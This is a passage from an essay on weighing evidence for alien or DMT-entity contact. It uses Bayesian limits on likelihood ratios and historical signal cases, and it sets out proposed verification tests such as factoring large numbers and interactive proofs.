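Witnesses after the second add almost nothing, because they can't make the shared cause any less likely. To get past 1,000, somebody would have to rule that cause out.

Culture is one shared cause of these reports, as it is for the beings people meet on DMT. Witnesses have also often learned what to believe from the same people. The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the government's term for UFOs), reviewed the historical record in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), it accepted that many people sincerely believe the stories because of their own experiences, those of people they trust, and media they think credible. Of these, only a person's own experience could make them a new witness.

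In the best-known recent testimony, a former intelligence officer, David Grusch, told Congress in July 2023 that the US government held material from alien craft, including "non-human" biological matter. Johnson (2023), in *Thinking critically to evaluate the new “news” about UFOs and aliens*, notes that Grusch was mostly passing on what others had told him. Agreement among several credible officials, which believers cite in reply, is weaker evidence if those officials share sources. If ten officials all heard the story from the same two colleagues, there are at most two witnesses, neither of whom has spoken publicly.

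Trained observers who have never met can also give matching but mistaken reports, because the same kind of object misled them all. AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* covers 44 reports of objects in space, 42 of them from civilian pilots. The office attributed every one to sunlight flashing off satellites, which can look like a bright orb for between a fraction of a second and several minutes. Pilots typically estimated the altitude of high objects at 45,000 to 60,000 feet, but many of those objects were also satellites, which orbit hundreds of kilometres up.

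Media selection also makes reports of contact look like stronger evidence than they are. If 10,000 people each have one chance in a thousand of a convincing but false encounter in a given year, about ten will have one. A documentary that interviews all ten will look impressive, because the other 9,990 people have nothing to describe. The ten may never have met, so their errors can be independent, but the film-maker chose them because they had made those errors. Anyone judging the film needs to know how many people could have had such an experience, and the film-maker has no reason to mention that number.

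### The limit set by ordinary explanations

The ceiling in the table holds for any evidence. Let f be the probability that we would have this evidence if there had been no contact, counting error, fraud and every other ordinary explanation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence given contact, divided by f. No probability exceeds 1, so:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/f

posterior odds ≤ prior odds/f

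Suppose the prior odds are one to a million and f is one in a thousand. The ratio can't exceed 1,000, even if the being was certain to produce exactly this evidence, so the odds afterwards are at best one to a thousand. The odds can reach even only if f is no larger than the prior odds, here one in a million. This is close to a numerical version of Hume's maxim, and it is more useful than the original because investigators can often estimate f and try to reduce it.

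People easily underestimate f by describing the evidence too narrowly. Your neighbour may be very unlikely to invent a visit from an angel. But if you searched the world's newspapers for such stories, your evidence is that somebody somewhere told one. With eight billion people, that is practically certain whether or not angels visit, so f is close to 1 and the story should barely change what you believe.

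Uncertainty about f also limits the ratio. An engineer might calculate that interference would imitate a certain signal only once in a billion cases. Suppose she allows a 1% chance of an oversight that would make the true figure one in a thousand. Averaged over the two possibilities, f is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the oversight. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 100,000, and refining the original calculation won't raise it, so she would do better to look for the oversight.

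A believer may object that prior odds of one to a million are far too pessimistic. With prior odds of one to ten and the same f of one in a thousand, the report could raise the odds to 100 to 1. The objection is fair, and it means the choice of prior needs to be justified. But the prior has to be for contact in the case at hand. Someone who thinks there is a good chance that aliens exist may still think it very unlikely that they caused the light over the car park.

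### Three signals from the sky

Astronomers have several times had to look for ordinary explanations for a signal that looked artificial. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd smudge on the chart paper from a new radio telescope. A faster recording showed pulses about 1.3 seconds apart, more regular than anything astronomers expected from a star. She and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, labelled the source LGM-1, for "little green men", only partly as a joke.

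The source kept time with the stars rather than the 24-hour day, which counted against most human interference. A second telescope picked it up, so the first was not at fault. Hewish looked for the changes in timing that a transmitter on an orbiting planet would produce, and found only those due to the Earth's own motion. Then, just before Christmas, Bell found another pulsing source elsewhere in the sky. Two alien civilisations signalling to us in the same way at the same time was much harder to believe than a new kind of star. Astronomers soon identified the sources, now called pulsars, as spinning neutron stars, the collapsed remains of much larger stars. Pulsars were not among the known natural causes that autumn, so an honest estimate of f had to allow for causes that nobody had observed.

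The "Wow!" signal is different because it has no generally accepted explanation. In August 1977 the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded a strong narrowband signal for 72 seconds, near the frequency at which hydrogen emits. Some SETI researchers had proposed that frequency as an obvious choice for contact between civilisations. The astronomer Jerry Ehman found the signal on a printout a few days later and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The telescope had two receivers that scanned the same patch of sky about three minutes apart, and only one of them recorded the signal. Later searches of the area found nothing. Astronomers have suggested natural causes, including a cloud of hydrogen that briefly brightened, but they have little to test without a repeat of the signal, so it has been neither confirmed as a detection nor shown to be a false alarm.

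The third case, blc1, shows how thorough the checking can be. In April 2019 the Breakthrough Listen project pointed the Parkes telescope in Australia at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and turned it elsewhere every half hour or so. A signal from the star should vanish whenever the telescope points away, while local interference usually remains. Software found more than four million narrowband signals in the data. About 5,000 seemed to appear only when the telescope was on target, and closer inspection ruled out all but one of those. Shane Smith, a student intern, found the remaining signal in 2020. It was near 982 megahertz, lasted for more than two hours and drifted slowly in frequency, as a signal from a transmitter on a moving planet might.

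The analysts then searched the same data for similar signals. They found dozens that drifted in the same way as blc1, at frequencies mathematically related to those of the clocks in ordinary electronics. Some of these signals were still there when the telescope pointed away from the star. The analysts concluded that signals from local electronics had mixed together to produce blc1, and that it had come and gone in step with the telescope's movements by coincidence.

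That coincidence looks less remarkable given how many signals astronomers check. If a set of checks wrongly passes one piece of interference in a million, and astronomers apply it to four million pieces, they should expect about four false candidates, all of which will look special because the checks filter out signals that don't.

These cases show that f is larger than it seems on the day of discovery, since ordinary causes have produced signals that experienced astronomers took seriously, but they don't show that the next candidate will be false. Hoel (2024), in *UFOs are a soft sci-fi genre*, expects even the first real evidence to come from far away, be poor in quality and leave scientists arguing, possibly for hundreds of years. As an early example he cites 53 stars whose light looks as if somebody had built structures around them to capture their energy. Dust around a star can also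 produce that kind of light, so this may be another false alarm.

### How the Rio scale grades a claim

The astronomers Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed the Rio scale in 2000. Its scores run from 0 to 10. In the revised version of 2018, the score is a product:

R = Q × δ

Q rates how much the discovery would matter if it were real, from 0 to 10. The credibility δ runs up to 1. The answers to the scale's questionnaire give a total J between 0 and 10, which a formula turns into credibility:

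δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

Two extra points on J therefore multiply δ by ten. A signal with a Q of 8 and a J of 8 has a δ of 0.1 and scores 0.8, which is very low. If further checks raise J to 10, it scores 8. The credibility of 0.00001 that blc1 received corresponds to a J of 0, at which the highest possible score, with a Q of 10, is 0.0001.

Multiplying a signal's importance (Q) by its credibility (δ) is a sensible way to keep an exciting but doubtful signal from sounding important, but very different situations can get the same score. A minor discovery that is certain (Q = 2, δ = 1) and a momentous one with 20% credibility (Q = 10, δ = 0.2) both score 2, though a government would want to treat them differently. Astronomers who announce a score should therefore publish Q and δ with it. They should also update the score as checks come in, because a low score in the first week may mean only that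 nobody has had time to examine the signal.

### Are some sightings evidence of visitors?

UFO sightings do badly by *Rio*'s standards, but some philosophers think this treatment is unfair. *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis* argues that alien activity on Earth is a rational hypothesis, meaning one that is not highly improbable, contradicts nothing well established and explains something otherwise unexplained. It concludes only that scientists should investigate the hypothesis openly. It answers the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence by arguing that a slow probe arriving from another star would overturn no scientific knowledge.

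Johnson disagrees. He says a visit would mean modern physics is fundamentally wrong, and that the chance of aliens even being able to come here while our species exists is near zero. The paper's argument is stronger here, because a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light breaks no known law and could have arrived by now if it set out early enough. Johnson is more convincing when he points out that people have often announced absolute proof of aliens, only for it to collapse.

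The paper also defends witnesses by citing cases in which scientists wrongly ignored them. Sailors described rogue waves for generations, but researchers took little notice until instruments on a Norwegian platform recorded one in 1995. Researchers also took little notice of reports of stones falling from the sky until 1803. Pilots reported flashes above thunderstorms for decades before anyone photographed one in 1989. These cases are good reasons to investigate reports, but in all three the witnesses saw something real that had a natural cause.

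Most sightings turn out to have ordinary causes, so sceptics infer that the rest probably do too. The paper compares this to drawing balls from a bin. If 95% are white and passing clouds hide the other 5%, we can assume the hidden ones are white only if clouds are no more likely to hide balls of another colour. The paper argues that we can't assume the unexplained sightings have ordinary causes, because sightings have nothing in common except that nobody has identified them.

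How much an unexplained case should change our beliefs depends on why it remains unexplained. If investigators had excellent data and were still baffled, the case may well differ from the ones they solved. If they had only a blurry video, the lack of data is enough to explain why they couldn't solve it. AARO archived 191 of the 319 reports in its latest annual review because they contained too little data to assess, and picked nine for further analysis by specialists. The sceptics' inference that unsolved cases resemble solved ones is reasonable for the 191 and weaker for the nine.

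Sceptics also say that an unexplained sighting is not evidence for any particular explanation. Johnson calls the mistake of treating it as evidence "mystery therefore magic". He tells his students that "I'm not as smart as I think I am" is always a better explanation than aliens. In probability theory, the sceptics' claim is slightly too strong, because ruling out one explanation raises the probability of each of the others in proportion to what it was before. Suppose an investigator starts with a 90% chance that an object was a balloon, 9.99% that it was some other ordinary thing or an error, and 0.01% that it was alien. If she then proves that it wasn't a balloon, the chance that it was alien rises tenfold, to 0.1%, so her work was evidence for aliens, but the chance of another ordinary cause or an error also rises tenfold, to 99.9%.

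A calculation in *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis* goes wrong here. It considers an event that only secret human technology or aliens could explain, and starts by giving secret technology a 99% chance. The paper assumes the chance that such a secret has come out rises steadily to 100% over 30 years. If nothing has come out after 20 years, the paper multiplies 99% by the one-third chance that the technology would still be secret, gets 33%, and gives the other 67% to aliens.

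Bayes' rule gives a very different answer, putting the probability of aliens at about 3%. The silence had a one-in-three chance if the technology was human and was certain if it was alien, so the odds in favour of humans fall from 99:1 to 33:1. Even that assumes that nothing else, such as a faulty radar, could explain the event.

The paper's main example is an encounter in November 2004, when the cruiser USS Princeton was exercising in the Pacific with the aircraft carrier Nimitz. Over several days its radar showed objects moving erratically, and its operator said that one fell from 28,000 feet to near sea level in 0.78 seconds. The Princeton directed two jets to the spot, where their four crew members saw a white, wingless object, 40 to 50 feet long, darting above a patch of churning water. It then vanished at great speed. Seconds later the ship's radar found an object about 60 miles away.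 The crew of another jet also filmed an object in infrared.

The paper finds each of the ordinary explanations improbable, including faulty radar, a submerging submarine and a distant aircraft, and points out that nearly all of them would have to be true together. This is a good argument against dismissing the case with a single phrase. But the radar, the crews and the video were not independent evidence, because the ship sent both the first jets and the later ones to places where its radar had shown an object.

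The fall of 28,000 feet also implies an average speed of about 11 kilometres a second, more than thirty times the speed of sound. An ordinary object would blaze like a meteor at that speed. Either the craft used physics we don't know, or the radar returns did not come from one falling object. The Navy has released none of the radar data, so outsiders can't tell which. Johnson says the object seems to leap suddenly at the end of the video because the camera lost its lock, while the object carried on as before.

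Another problem is that, on the paper's own theory, alien probes would hide from us. If they hide well, a sighting is unlikely even if they are here. Suppose hidden probes had a one in a hundred chance of producing a case like the Nimitz one, and ordinary causes had a one in a thousand chance. The likelihood ratio would be 10, far below the limit of 1,000. The paper argues that spies make mistakes and may sometimes show themselves on purpose, such as to test a country's defences. That raises the first probability somewhat, but the better the probes hide, the less any sighting can support the claim that they are here.

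To settle a claim of alien contact, Skeptic's *What Would Falsify Belief in Aliens?* (2026) asks for a body, a spacecraft or something as plain to everyone as the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. The article replies to Émile Kinley-Gauthier, who objects that phones can't film fast craft at 30,000 feet and that a secret programme would keep its specimens secret. Both points are reasonable, but they only explain why we lack such evidence, and we are still left with just the testimony. The article's author has bet the astronomer Avi Loeb $1,000 that nobody will discover or disclose alien life or technology by the end of 2030.

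### The files released in 2026

In February 2026 President Trump announced that he would direct agencies to release government files on UFOs and extraterrestrial life. The first files appeared on 8 May. By the sixth release, in September, there were 447 files, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Releases New Batch of Declassified UAP Files*. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026) reported that an eighth release followed on 20 November.

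The contents are very mixed. OPB's *UFO files spanning decades are released by Defense Department* (2026) describes Cold War reports of rotating saucers and recent sightings of metallic ellipses. The files also include debriefings of Apollo astronauts. In one, Buzz Aldrin describes an object that may have been a piece of his own rocket. The second release added more than 40 videos that members of Congress had asked for. The fifth, according to KKTV's *Fifth batch of UFO files released contains CIA notes, artistic renderings* (2026), included CIA notes from the 1960s and artists' impressions of sightings. An artist's impression can make a sighting more vivid, but it adds no information to the witness's account.

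In a recording from March 1952, Captain Edward Ruppelt described the Air Force's investigation. He said that about 20% of some 800 cases remained unexplained after technical analysis, and that these came from credible military personnel, airline pilots and other qualified observers. This suggests that careful people see strange things too, but it doesn't establish what they saw, and the satellite flashes show that qualified observers can share an error.

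Officials did not conclude that any of the files show alien activity. The Department of War's *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026) calls them unresolved cases, meaning that the government can't say definitively what people observed, sometimes because it lacks data. When the first files came out, the Department of War said that analysts had not yet tried to resolve the anomalies in many of them. A sample case on AARO's *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative* is thirty seconds of phone video, which AARO found insufficient to judge. The same page states that no redaction conceals the discovery of UAP.

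Because the government reports its solved cases separately, anyone who reads only these files sees a selected sample, like the viewer of the documentary with ten witnesses. We should expect a large collection of unresolved cases whether or not aliens are here, so its size is almost no evidence that they are. Scientific American's *The Pentagon just started releasing UFO files* quotes Sean Kirkpatrick, a former director of AARO, as saying that releasing the files without analysis or context would only fuel speculation. Supporters of disclosure welcomed the files as a step towards openness, and they also have a point, because outsiders can't check the government's judgement without the material.

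The government's analysis is in AARO's annual report, published in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon investigating mysterious UAP event reported by the Navy near Virginia’s coast* (2026). The report covers data only up to May 2025, so it is not a verdict on the PURSUE files. AARO resolved 370 cases during the year, 114 of them new, and attributed all of them to ordinary things such as balloons, birds, aircraft, drones, satellites and, in one case, a man with a jet pack. It found no evidence that the government or any company had ever captured material from UAP, which agrees with its 2024 review. Roll Call (2024) reported that the earlier review concluded that the alleged programmes to copy alien craft either did not exist or were secret projects unrelated to aliens.

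The report leaves some cases unresolved. A few accounts from near sensitive sites suggested performance beyond known technology but included no technical data. Two described interference with an aircraft's electronics, and AARO had not decided whether UAP were responsible. The Navy also reported about 100 unidentified objects in the air off Virginia and two surface vessels that were probably uncrewed. AARO is still investigating the Navy report, though the vessels make drones a more natural first guess than extraterrestrial visitors.

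## Tests that an outside mind could pass and a person could not

A report of contact usually depends on the word of the person who makes it. A test could remove most of that dependence if it used a problem that nobody on Earth could solve but whose answer anyone could check. If a being supplied the right answer, it would hardly matter whether the person who passed it on was honest, sober or sane.

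### Hard to solve but easy to check

Such a test needs a problem whose answer is hard to find and easy to check. The usual example is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to make a given number. (A prime is a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) If you tried to factor 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, the first to work would be the 23rd, which is 83. To check the answer, you only need to multiply 83 by 97.

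The difference in difficulty between multiplying primes and recovering them from their product grows quickly with the size of the number. A patient person could multiply two 50-digit primes on paper in a day, but they might need about 10⁴⁸ divisions to recover them from the 100-digit product by trying each prime in turn. Computers have much better methods and can now factor a 100-digit product easily, but factoring one with several hundred digits is still far beyond any published method for ordinary computers.

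Nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard, so someone may yet find a fast method. Mathematicians already know one that would work on a large enough quantum computer. The test is therefore only as reliable as our knowledge of what other people can do.

### Rodriguez's experiments

The computer scientist Rodriguez (2006), in *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, proposed using factoring to find out what people meet when they take DMT. He set out three interpretations:

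1. The experience is a hallucination that the brain makes up afresh each time.
2. It is a consistent private world, where one person can meet the same beings again but nobody else can go.
3. It is a shared world that exists whether or not anyone is visiting.

To test whether expectation produces the beings people meet on DMT, Rodriguez proposed giving the drug to people who had never heard of it and telling them to expect only sights and sounds. If they met no beings, other people's encounters would probably be a product of expectation. He thought Rick Strassman's study in the 1990s had in effect done this already, because unsuspecting volunteers had met beings. But later in his paper he described those volunteers as experienced with DMT or similar drugs, so they may not have been unsuspecting. He also conceded that the drug might simply act on parts of the brain that represent human forms.

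The factoring test applies to the second interpretation. The volunteer memorises a number that isn't prime, asks the beings to factor it, and brings back one of its prime factors. In another version, the volunteer asks the beings to keep the answer until the next visit. Receiving it then would suggest that their world had continued between visits.

To test the third interpretation, one volunteer gives the beings a number that nobody else knows, and a second volunteer later takes the drug and tries to get one of its factors from them. Rodriguez wanted the beings to do a calculation rather than just pass on the number, because telepathy between the volunteers could explain the second volunteer receiving the same number.

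Rodriguez's test uses a number that is too easy to factor. His example, 23,467, is 31 × 757, and it doesn't meet his own condition that the task must require "a technologically advanced space". Because 31 is the eleventh prime, anyone who divides by the primes in order will find it at the eleventh attempt. A volunteer could also guess, since any composite number of this size has a prime factor below 154, and there are only 36 primes in that range. If 36 volunteers each picked one at random, we should expect about one success, and Rodriguez says that a single success would be enough. The version with two visits is weaker still, because the volunteer could factor the number at home between them.

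He kept the numbers short because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and DMT users are with the beings for only about five minutes. He adds that the volunteer may be too intoxicated to ask, the question may not get through, and the beings may not understand our mathematics. A failure would therefore tell us little, as with Gallimore's proposed tests, and a success with a five-digit number would also tell us very little.

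### A number that nobody can factor

The pseudonymous writer gwern (2018) worked out what a convincing version would take in *Estimated Cost of the DMT Machine Elves Prime Factorization Experiment*, and extended the estimate in *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*. His number is much longer because it must be too hard for any computer on Earth to factor, as well as for the volunteer.

In 2009 researchers used about 2,000 years of processor time to factor RSA-768, a 232-digit product of two primes of similar size. Google has several million processors, so it could have done this in hours. By March 2025 people had factored numbers of this kind with up to 250 digits. gwern therefore first suggested using an 800-digit number for the test, and later considered 400 digits. By the standard formula for the best known method, factoring a 400-digit number of this kind would take about 1.6 million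 times as much work as RSA-768. Several million processors would need around a thousand years at 2009 speeds, which is a comfortable margin. An 800-digit number would take about ten billion times as much work as a 400-digit one.

RSA-768 belongs to a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA Laboratories published to encourage research, with prizes of up to $200,000. Even the numbers on the list that nobody has factored yet would be a weak test of the beings, because the company made them by multiplying primes, so somebody's computer once held the answers. As gwern points out, real machine elves are so improbable that if a volunteer came back with the right factors, we should conclude that someone had stolen them. If the odds that the elves exist are one to a trillion and the chance of a theft is one in a million, then by the 1/f limit on likelihood ratios, a correct answer would raise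 the odds to at most one to a million.

For the same reason, an experimenter can't make a number by multiplying two secret primes, because the experimenter would know the answer. The number has to be one whose factors nobody has ever known. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If p is a prime other than 2, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 is not prime, and we have learned this without finding 3 or 5. A computer can do the same with a 400-digit number in a moment.

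The experimenters also have to convince outsiders that they did not build the number from secret primes. *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* recommends a "nothing-up-my-sleeve number", which comes from a rule that leaves no room for cheating, such as taking the first 400 digits of π. But such a number is often easier to factor than its length suggests. In a random 400-digit number, the largest prime factor has about 250 digits on average and the second largest only about 84. Once a computer has found all the smaller factors, the largest is whatever remains. Experimenters would therefore have to test many candidates and discard any that a long search could factor.

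### Bringing back the answer

The number to be factored is easier to learn than its factors. Trained memorisers can learn 800 digits in an hour, and gwern allowed a beginner 30 hours of practice. The factors limit how long the number can be, because together they have about as many digits as the number itself and the volunteer has to memorise them while on the drug. This is why he considered 400 digits. If such a number is the product of two 200-digit primes, the volunteer needs to bring back only one, since division gives the other. In 2015 the record for memorising digits spoken at one per second was 456, so a champion could manage 200 when sober.

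The test would also take too long. At one digit per second, reciting a 400-digit question takes nearly seven minutes and hearing a 200-digit answer takes more than three, about twice Rodriguez's five minutes in total. The controlled infusion that Gallimore and his colleagues want to use would help, since according to The Debrief it can keep the experience steady for up to an hour. A recording device would help even more, because a volunteer who could type each digit as it arrived would not have to remember any of them. Rodriguez mentions an "experiential typewriter" with which Timothy Leary's subjects reported what was happening to them on DMT in the 1960s.

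Gwern estimated that asking a single question would cost $370 in 2015 prices, which is modest by the standards of research. That included $130 for enough DMT for 19 sessions and $240 for the time spent practising. He expected the sessions to produce three or four encounters, and guessed that a volunteer would remember to ask the question in a quarter to a third of them, based on studies of lucid dreaming in which people try to signal from inside a dream. The estimate is rough, partly because he took 20% to be the share of sessions that produce beings, whereas Rodriguez gives it as the share of volunteers who reported them.

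He concluded that even $35 a question would be too much on any reasonable view of the elves. This is less clear than he suggests, because if proof of another world were worth a trillion dollars, a $35 question would be worth the money at any chance of success above one in 29 billion, and nobody can reliably estimate a probability that small.

### Shorter questions and other tests

A 2019 essay on the blog Qualia Computing, *Break Out of the Simulation Day*, suggests looking for problems whose answers are hard to compute but easier to say and remember. The answer can't be too short, because a computer could find it by trying every possibility. A billion computers, each trying a billion possibilities a second, would take about 32,000 years to try all 10³⁰ possible 30-digit answers. About 30 digits would therefore be enough if no method were faster than trial and error.

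Factoring doesn't meet that condition, since much better methods exist, but some scrambling functions, called hash functions, are thought to. They turn any text into a fixed-length code, and nobody knows a practical way to run the good ones backwards. An experimenter could ask for a text whose code begins with 30 zeros. Nobody would know the answer beforehand, and anyone with a laptop could check it. However, the being would have to know the function, which takes far longer to explain than multiplication.

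The question can also be short even when the number is long. The number 2¹²⁷⁷ − 1 has 385 digits but takes a few seconds to say. If a number of this kind had resisted factoring, a volunteer could ask for its factors in one sentence. A transmitter on another planet could send the factors unprompted, since mathematicians anywhere might take an interest in such numbers. A one-way radio message could therefore include evidence of the sender's ability.

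A reader of gwern's estimate suggested a verifiable delay function but did not say how it would work in practice. Such a function requires a long series of steps done in order, so a million processors finish it hardly any sooner than one, but the result is quick to check. A being's answer would be impressive only if it arrived before the fastest processor on Earth could have finished. Experimenters would no longer need to worry that somebody could pass the test by using a very large number of computers.

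*Break Out of the Simulation Day* describes two other kinds of test. One, like Gallimore's hidden-colour test, asks for a fact that the volunteer can't know, such as what is in a sealed box or which numbers will win tomorrow's lottery. The other looks for a physical effect on the brain. Some users say that beings jerk their limbs about against their will. The essay proposes recording brain activity to see whether an outside rhythm is pulling the brain's own rhythms off their natural frequencies, as one vibrating object can disturb another.

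This test requires a complete list of the rhythms a brain can produce, and nobody has one. A drugged brain may have rhythms that researchers have not recorded, and the heartbeat, breathing and scanner add their own. Even a rhythm from outside the person could come from a machine or a magnetic field with no mind behind it. The essay does not predict a positive result.

### Attempts so far

Nobody has published a verified case of an outside mind passing such a test. Singing to the Plants' *Testing the Spirits* (2007) reports that James Kent, a former editor of the magazine Entheogen Review, asked a DMT elf for a prime factor of 23,788. In reply he saw an undulating Twinkie squirting on a rotating lotus. The number is even, so 2 would have been a correct answer. Kent's long-standing doubt that the beings were real would not have made the question harder, though a believer might say it put them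 off.

Other users who informally asked the beings mathematical and philosophical questions describe being ignored, mocked, or given answers so vague that anyone could have invented them. *Break Out of the Simulation Day* says that many people claim to have learned something valuable from the beings, but that its author had seen no credible report of a correct answer about hidden facts.

In *RASFSI 3*, a meditator describes repeatedly meeting a being, possibly himself, who showed him orderly arrangements of coloured balls. He guessed that they might represent a machine for factoring numbers quickly. A working method would be better evidence than a single answer, since other people could try it on numbers they chose. But he offers only a possible design and no factored number, and a person who thinks about number patterns for long enough can also come up with a design.

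### Beings who decline the test

Scott Alexander's short story *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* (2015) imagines beings who can pass such a test but don't give the answer. A man on DMT asks a cactus person and a big green bat to factor a 100-digit number, and they reply only "universal love" and "transcendent joy". He explains that a correct answer would persuade crowds of people to come and listen, which would increase love and joy in the world. The bat compares him to a driver who has forgotten how to get out of his car and keeps asking which button to press. When he begs them to factor the number, the bat begs him to get out of the car. After he leaves, the cactus person and the bat confirm that they found the same two factors.

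The man's question would have failed as a test even if they had answered it, because he could have seen the answer before and forgotten it. His number is RSA-100, the first on the RSA list, and its factors have been public since April 1991.

The story's main point is that a being might be able to pass the test but see no reason to. Proof might not matter to it, or it might think our wish for proof is what is wrong with us. Singing to the Plants says something similar about plant spirits, who may think there are better questions, such as how to heal a broken person. A real being could reasonably have these motives. But an imaginary being can also talk about love or healing, because the person imagining it can, whereas it can't factor a 400-digit number.

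A reader of gwern's estimate drew the opposite lesson. Since a superior mind could prove itself quite easily, any supposed contact that refuses is suspect. How suspect depends on what the being wants. Suppose an imaginary being never proves itself, a real one that wants us to believe in it refuses one time in five, and a real one that doesn't care refuses 19 times in 20. A refusal then cuts the odds of a real being that wants our belief to a fifth of what they were, but lowers the odds of one that doesn't care by only 5%.

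So the cactus person's indifference is a good defence only for a being that asks nothing of us, since one that has a warning for humanity or wants to be obeyed needs people to believe it. The remaining excuse is that the volunteer asked the wrong being. *Break Out of the Simulation Day* points out that, with so many kinds of being reported, nobody can count on reaching a reasonable one. But this excuse becomes less convincing with each failure. *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* calculates that if we started with no idea how often the beings respond, and ten questions brought no answers, we could be 95% confident that they respond less than about 28% of the time.

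### Checking a claim through questions

A factoring problem has a short answer that anyone can check quickly. Some other claims, such as the claim that White can always force a win at chess, have no such answer. Computer scientists developed interactive proofs for these claims in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak checker can verify a far stronger prover's claims by asking it questions, without having to trust it.

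One of the simplest concerns graphs, which here means sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other just by relabelling the dots. There are more than three million ways to relabel ten dots, and about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to relabel a hundred. Suppose a being claims that no relabelling will turn graph A into graph B. It can't show us every relabelling, but we can check the claim like this:

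1. We toss a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. We shuffle the labels of the chosen graph at random and send the result to the being.
3. The being says which graph we started with.
4. We repeat this with new tosses and new shuffles.

If the graphs differ in more than their labels, a powerful enough being can always tell which one we shuffled. If only their labels differ, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so even an infinitely intelligent being could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is one in 1,048,576, so we can check the being's claim that the graphs differ without solving the problem ourselves.

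The method shows that the claim is true, but it would be a poor way to identify a superintelligence, since ordinary software can quickly tell most pairs of graphs apart. It also works only if the result of the coin toss stays secret. Some of the DMT users whom Rodriguez quotes believed that the beings could read their thoughts. If the person asking knew how the coin had landed, a mind-reader with no mathematical ability could pass, so a computer would have to toss it and hide the result from everyone in the room.

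In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a prover can establish to a fast checker through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates this with an alien who comes to Earth and claims to know perfect chess. We could play against it and lose every game, but that would show only that it plays better than we do. By Shamir's theorem, the alien could convince us that its claim about the best possible play was correct, even though we could never work through all the games ourselves. (Strictly, the theorem covers chess on boards of any size, with a limit on how fast the length of a game can grow with the board.)

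The proof turns a question about a game into one about a very long calculation, then catches any lie by checking the calculation at random points. For example, the formula 3x + 2y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, has the values 0, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. A lying prover claims that they add up to 12.

- We ask for the total as a formula in x alone. The true one is 7x + 2, which gives 2 and 9 and so adds up to 11. To get 12, the liar has to send something else, such as 8x + 2.
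- We pick a random number for x, say 5. The liar's formula gives 42 when the true value is 37, so the liar now has to defend 42.
- We ask for a formula in y alone, with x fixed at 5. The true one is 7y + 15. To get 42, the liar sends something like 12y + 15.
- We pick a random number for y, say 3. The liar's formula gives 51. We put x = 5 and y = 3 into the original formula, get 36, and have caught the lie.

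Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the liar can escape in a given round only if we happen to pick the crossing point. If we choose from a million numbers, the chance is at most one in a million. With 200 variables, no computer could add up all 2²⁰⁰ values, but the exchange would take only 200 rounds. Shamir showed how to put every problem in PSPACE into a similar form while keeping the formulas short enough to send.

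The chess proof would be very slow with a distant alien, because each question depends on the answer before it. The 20 shuffled graphs are easier, because we could send them all at once. A prover could also fit a long proof into a single message by using a hash function to compute the checker's "random" choices from its own earlier statements. But then a liar could try one false proof after another until the choices happened to suit it. Human cryptographers assume that nobody has enough computing power to do this, which may not hold for a superintelligence.

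None of this would work against a simulator, which could simply look at the coin.

### What a pass would prove

Of the five propositions in a claim of contact, these tests bear most directly on capability, but even there they give limited evidence. A being that factors a 400-digit number has shown only that it is very good at factoring. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than we are, and chess programs beat every human player, but neither is a superintelligence. To test for superintelligence, we would need tasks from nearly every field, and for some fields, such as wisdom, nobody has a problem whose answer is easy to check.

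It is harder to establish where a correct answer came from. *LSD and Quantum Measurements*, another essay from Qualia Computing, objects that the drug might give a volunteer unusual mathematical powers, like those of the calculating prodigy Daniel Tammet, and that the volunteer might then credit the answer to an imaginary being. This is a serious problem for Rodriguez's five-digit numbers, but much less so for 400-digit numbers, which would take about 10²⁶ steps by known methods. Even if all of a brain's roughly 86 billion neurons fired at top speed and every firing counted as a step, the brain would complete only about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps in five minutes.

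Someone else on Earth is a more plausible source. A government might have a secret quantum computer, or a mathematician might have found a fast method and used it for a hoax. Rodriguez's test with two volunteers would not rule this out, because a hoaxer could help the second one. Strict isolation would rule it out, but the result would then depend on the honesty of whoever ran the experiment. A correct answer that arrived by email would be weaker evidence of an outside mind than the same answer from a volunteer in a sealed room.

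AI has made this problem worse for tests that ask for a new proof. In 2000, an anonymous letter containing a correct proof of a famous conjecture would have pointed to a very gifted mathematician. By 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics, so such a letter could also have come from anyone with access to a strong enough model, including an unreleased one. Suppose that the chance of receiving such a proof without any outside mind has risen from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The maximum likelihood ratio in favour of an outside mind has then fallen from 10,000 to 10.

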